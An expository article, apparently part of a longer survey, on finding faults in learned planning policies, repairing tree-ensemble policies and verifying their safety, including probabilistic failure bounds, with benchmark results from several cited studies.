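A failing run doesn't show which decision was wrong. Jain and colleagues call a state a bug if the policy can fail from there although a safe policy exists. If a car accelerates towards a wall, earlier states of its trip are also bugs, including the one at the corner it turned 27 steps before. A fault is a decision that is taken in a safe state and has at least one unsafe outcome. In the corridor run, the first four states are bugs, but the only fault is the walk from column 2, lane 3, where the robot should have stepped in once more. The last two walks aren't faults because the robot had no alternative.

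To find the faults, the program works backwards through the run and decides which states are safe, reusing earlier results. This requires considering the planner's choices again, which is the EXPTIME-complete problem, but only for the states on the run and the possible outcomes of the actions taken there. One run can contain several faults, because a robot that enters the unsafe region may get out by luck and then make another bad decision.

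The experiments compared four ways of deciding whether a state is safe: TarjanSafe, LAO*, value iteration (which recomputes the values of all states until they settle) and LRTDP (which updates values along simulated runs). The experiments also tested versions that only consider policies that depart from the learned one at most *r* times in any run. Each departure adds 1 to a run's total, and reaching a fail state adds *r* + 1. A state passes if some policy keeps the worst-case total at or below *r*. The corridor robot passes with *r* = 1 because changing one decision per run, to take an extra step in, is enough to make its policy safe.

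The benchmarks included sliding-tile puzzles, the blocksworld, truck and control problems later used to test iPI, and Beluga, an abstract version of a logistics problem at Airbus. The policies were small neural networks, and each test of a state was limited to 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory. Value iteration almost always ran out of memory while listing the states. The other three algorithms decided almost all test states in a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe was the fastest overall, although LRTDP did slightly better on the hardest proofs that a state is unsafe.

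Limiting the departures to one or two didn't confirm bugs any faster, and it missed many of them. Safe policies often loop, and a departure inside a loop recurs without limit. TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86 per cent of whole runs, and nearly always exactly one. The other 14 per cent are not necessarily failures of the algorithm, since a run that starts in an unsafe state may contain no fault.

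### Repairing the policy

Once developers know the faults, they can change the policy to decide differently in those states. This is awkward in a neural network, where any weight may affect the decision. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues work with tree ensembles instead. In each decision tree, a state passes through tests such as "is the lane below 3?" until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score for each action. The ensemble adds the scores from all its trees and selects the available action with the highest total.

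Only one leaf per tree affects the decision in a given state. For each fault, the repair program requires some other available action to score higher than the faulty one in the fault's state. It meets these conditions with the smallest possible sum of absolute changes to the leaf scores. If the trees don't separate two fault states and their conditions conflict, the program adds a tree that does.

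The full procedure repeats fuzzing, fault analysis and repair, keeping every condition from earlier rounds. When it finds no new faults, it calls a verifier, and if the verifier finds a failing run, the procedure continues from that run. If the problem has finitely many states and at least one safe policy, the procedure provably ends with a safe policy, given unlimited time and memory.

Cascioli and colleagues started from ensembles of 20 trees trained to imitate neural policies. Where a problem had enough initial states, they repaired the policy using 10,000 of them and measured the effect on 10,000 others. An "unsafe start" in the table is an initial state from which they found the policy can fail. The "exact patches" column shows the results when the program overrides the policy only in the fault states.

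| Problem | Unsafe starts before | After repair | With exact patches | Runs reaching the goal before | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga, five jigs | 100% | 0% | 100% | 69.4% | 100% |
| One-way truck, large | 100% | 1.2% | 95.3% | 0% | 98.8% |
| One-way truck, large, with ice and parking | 99.9% | 21.1% | 99.7% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Two-way truck, small, with ice | 100% | 0% | 99.2% | 17.2% | 13.8% |
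| Car following another | 22.4% | 0% | 22.4% | 77.6% | 100% |
| Blocksworld, cost-aware policy | 1.3% | 0% | 0.9% | 91.8% | 37.3% |

The exact patches cover the same faults but achieve little, so most of the improvement comes from changing the policy in other states that share leaves with a fault state. These extra changes can also do harm. In blocksworld, the repaired policy often went in circles, which is safe but doesn't reach the goal. Most repairs took seconds, but the solver needed 45 hours for the Beluga problem in the table, which had 2,574 faults.

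An entry of 0 per cent covers only the initial states in the test, so it does not prove that the policy is safe. The verifiers proved the final policy safe on nine of the 47 problems. On most of the others, the verifier or an earlier step ran out of time or memory.

### Verifying groups of states

Verification has to cover every run, so it needs a way to treat many states together. Policy predicate abstraction groups states that satisfy the same conditions from a chosen list, as Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. The verifier draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy's action in at least one state of the first group can lead to a state in the second. It finds these arrows by giving a solver logical formulas that include the policy's entire neural network.

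Every real run follows the arrows, but the arrows may also allow runs that can't happen, because an arrow may start from a different state in the group than the one the previous arrow reached. The groups therefore over-approximate what the policy can reach. If no path of arrows leads from a group containing an initial state to one containing a fail state, the policy is safe.

Suppose the corridor policy steps in from column 1, lane 1, and from lanes 1 to 3 of column 2, and walks everywhere else. Three conditions are enough to verify this policy: "lane 0", "column at most 2" and "column + lane at least 6". A walk adds 1 to the column and takes at most 1 from the lane, so it never lowers their sum. The robot leaves column 2 only from lane 4, where the sum is 6, so the sum is at least 6 from then on. The sum in lane 0 is at most 5, so the robot can't reach lane 0 after column 2. The three conditions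 divide the states into six groups. One group contains exactly the three unsafe states outside the stairwell, and no arrow leads to it from any group the robot can reach. Adding thirty lamps would still leave six groups, provided that the policy's decisions don't depend on the lamps.

The verifier has to find such conditions itself. It starts with the fail condition, "lane 0", which gives only two groups. An arrow leads from the safe-looking group to the stairwell because the robot can slip there from column 4, lane 1. But the robot starts in column 1, lane 2, and can't fall in one step, so the danger is spurious. The verifier then adds conditions that rule out this path and tries again.

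Some spurious paths would be possible under a different policy. Suppose each column is a group, with the stairwell separate. The policy has the robot walk from column 2, lane 4, so there is an arrow from column 2 to column 3, and another from column 3 into the stairwell. A robot that walked from column 2, lane 2, could follow this path and fall, but the policy has it step in there instead. The verifier therefore adds a condition that separates lane 2 from lane 4. With repeated splits, it gradually traces the boundary between states where the policy chooses different actions. In the worst case it continues until every group contains a single state.

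Jain, Cascioli and colleagues extended predicate abstraction from neural networks to tree ensembles in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, but binary decision diagrams now seem to work better for tree ensembles. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller store the reachable states as a diagram and work out the policy's decisions only for states the search has just reached. Their best version settled 27 of 30 policies within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, while predicate abstraction settled 26. On one problem with six blocks, their version took 138 seconds instead of 3,153. No method could determine whether one policy with eight blocks was safe, but their search showed that no run fails within 28 steps.

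These results are consistent with the failure of decision diagrams on Schmalz and Jain's benchmarks, where the diagrams had to describe all unsafe states, working backwards. Here they describe only the states one policy can reach.

Developers can also start with a kind of policy that is easier to verify. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Scherer Putrich, Nico Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026) trained networks whose neurons are logical formulas with true/false values. These networks often learned competitive policies and were much faster to verify than standard networks.

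### Bounds on the probability of failure

Vinzent and colleagues extended predicate abstraction to actions with probabilistic outcomes. The verifier then checks whether a policy's probability of failure exceeds a limit.

A single failing path no longer proves the policy unsafe, because its probability may be tiny. The verifier has to collect paths until their total probability exceeds the limit, and that total can be misleading even if every path is real. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and the verifier finds two paths with a probability of 6 per cent each. If they begin in different initial states in the same group, these paths give each state a risk of only 6 per cent, not 12. The verifier then adds conditions that separate the two states.

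The algorithm can also narrow down the probability of failure from the worst initial state. Paths that the policy can actually follow give a lower bound, and the groups give an upper bound. Vinzent's team tested it on 32 combinations of problem and policy, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes for each. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons.

| Problem | Neurons per layer | Probability of failure | Time |
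|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks, cost-ignoring policy | 16 | 37–41% | 18 s |
| Four blocks, cost-ignoring policy | 64 | 17–19% | 2.1 h |
| Six blocks, cost-ignoring policy | 32 | 27–30% | 4.0 h |
| Eight blocks, cost-ignoring policy | 32 | 95–100% | 8.7 h |
| Transport, all four policies | 16 or 32 | 10–100% | unfinished |

The algorithm finished on 16 of the 32 policies. Ten of those 16 fail at least 95 per cent of the time, and the best fails at least 17 per cent of the time. The bounds are good enough to reject a bad policy. The experiments don't show whether the algorithm could certify a policy that fails once in ten thousand runs, which is closer to what a safety engineer would need.

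Standard probabilistic model checkers did far worse. Vinzent's team tried five (Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET) in various configurations. Storm solved one problem with six blocks in 180 seconds, compared with 79 seconds for the new algorithm. Otherwise, all five ran out of time or memory on every problem. None of them has special support for neural networks, so the team had to write each network into the model as an ordinary component.

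### Faults found and faults ruled out

Any fault that the pipeline reports is real in the model, because the search has proved that the robot was safe before the decision and that one outcome of the decision makes it unsafe. But finding no faults doesn't prove that the policy is safe. On two of the icy two-way truck problems, Cascioli's team ran the repair procedure without a verifier until it stopped, and the resulting policies could still fail from 29 and 46 per cent of the test's initial states. When a verifier supplied the failing runs that fuzzing had missed, further repairs produced policies that the verifier could prove safe.

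That proof covers every run in the model but, like a shield, does not protect against outcomes the model omits. For example, if the robot can slip two lanes at once, the sum of column and lane can fall, and the argument for the verified policy no longer holds. Fuzzing on the same model would also miss this, because it only picks outcomes the model lists.

Tests on the real robot can reveal the omission. In the model, any failing run that starts in a safe state must contain a fault, because it has to cross into the unsafe region. If a real run starts in a safe state and fails, but the analysis finds no fault in it, either the model lacks an outcome or the robot's sensors misread a state. But the developers have to wait for such a run, which can take a long time if the omitted outcome is rare.
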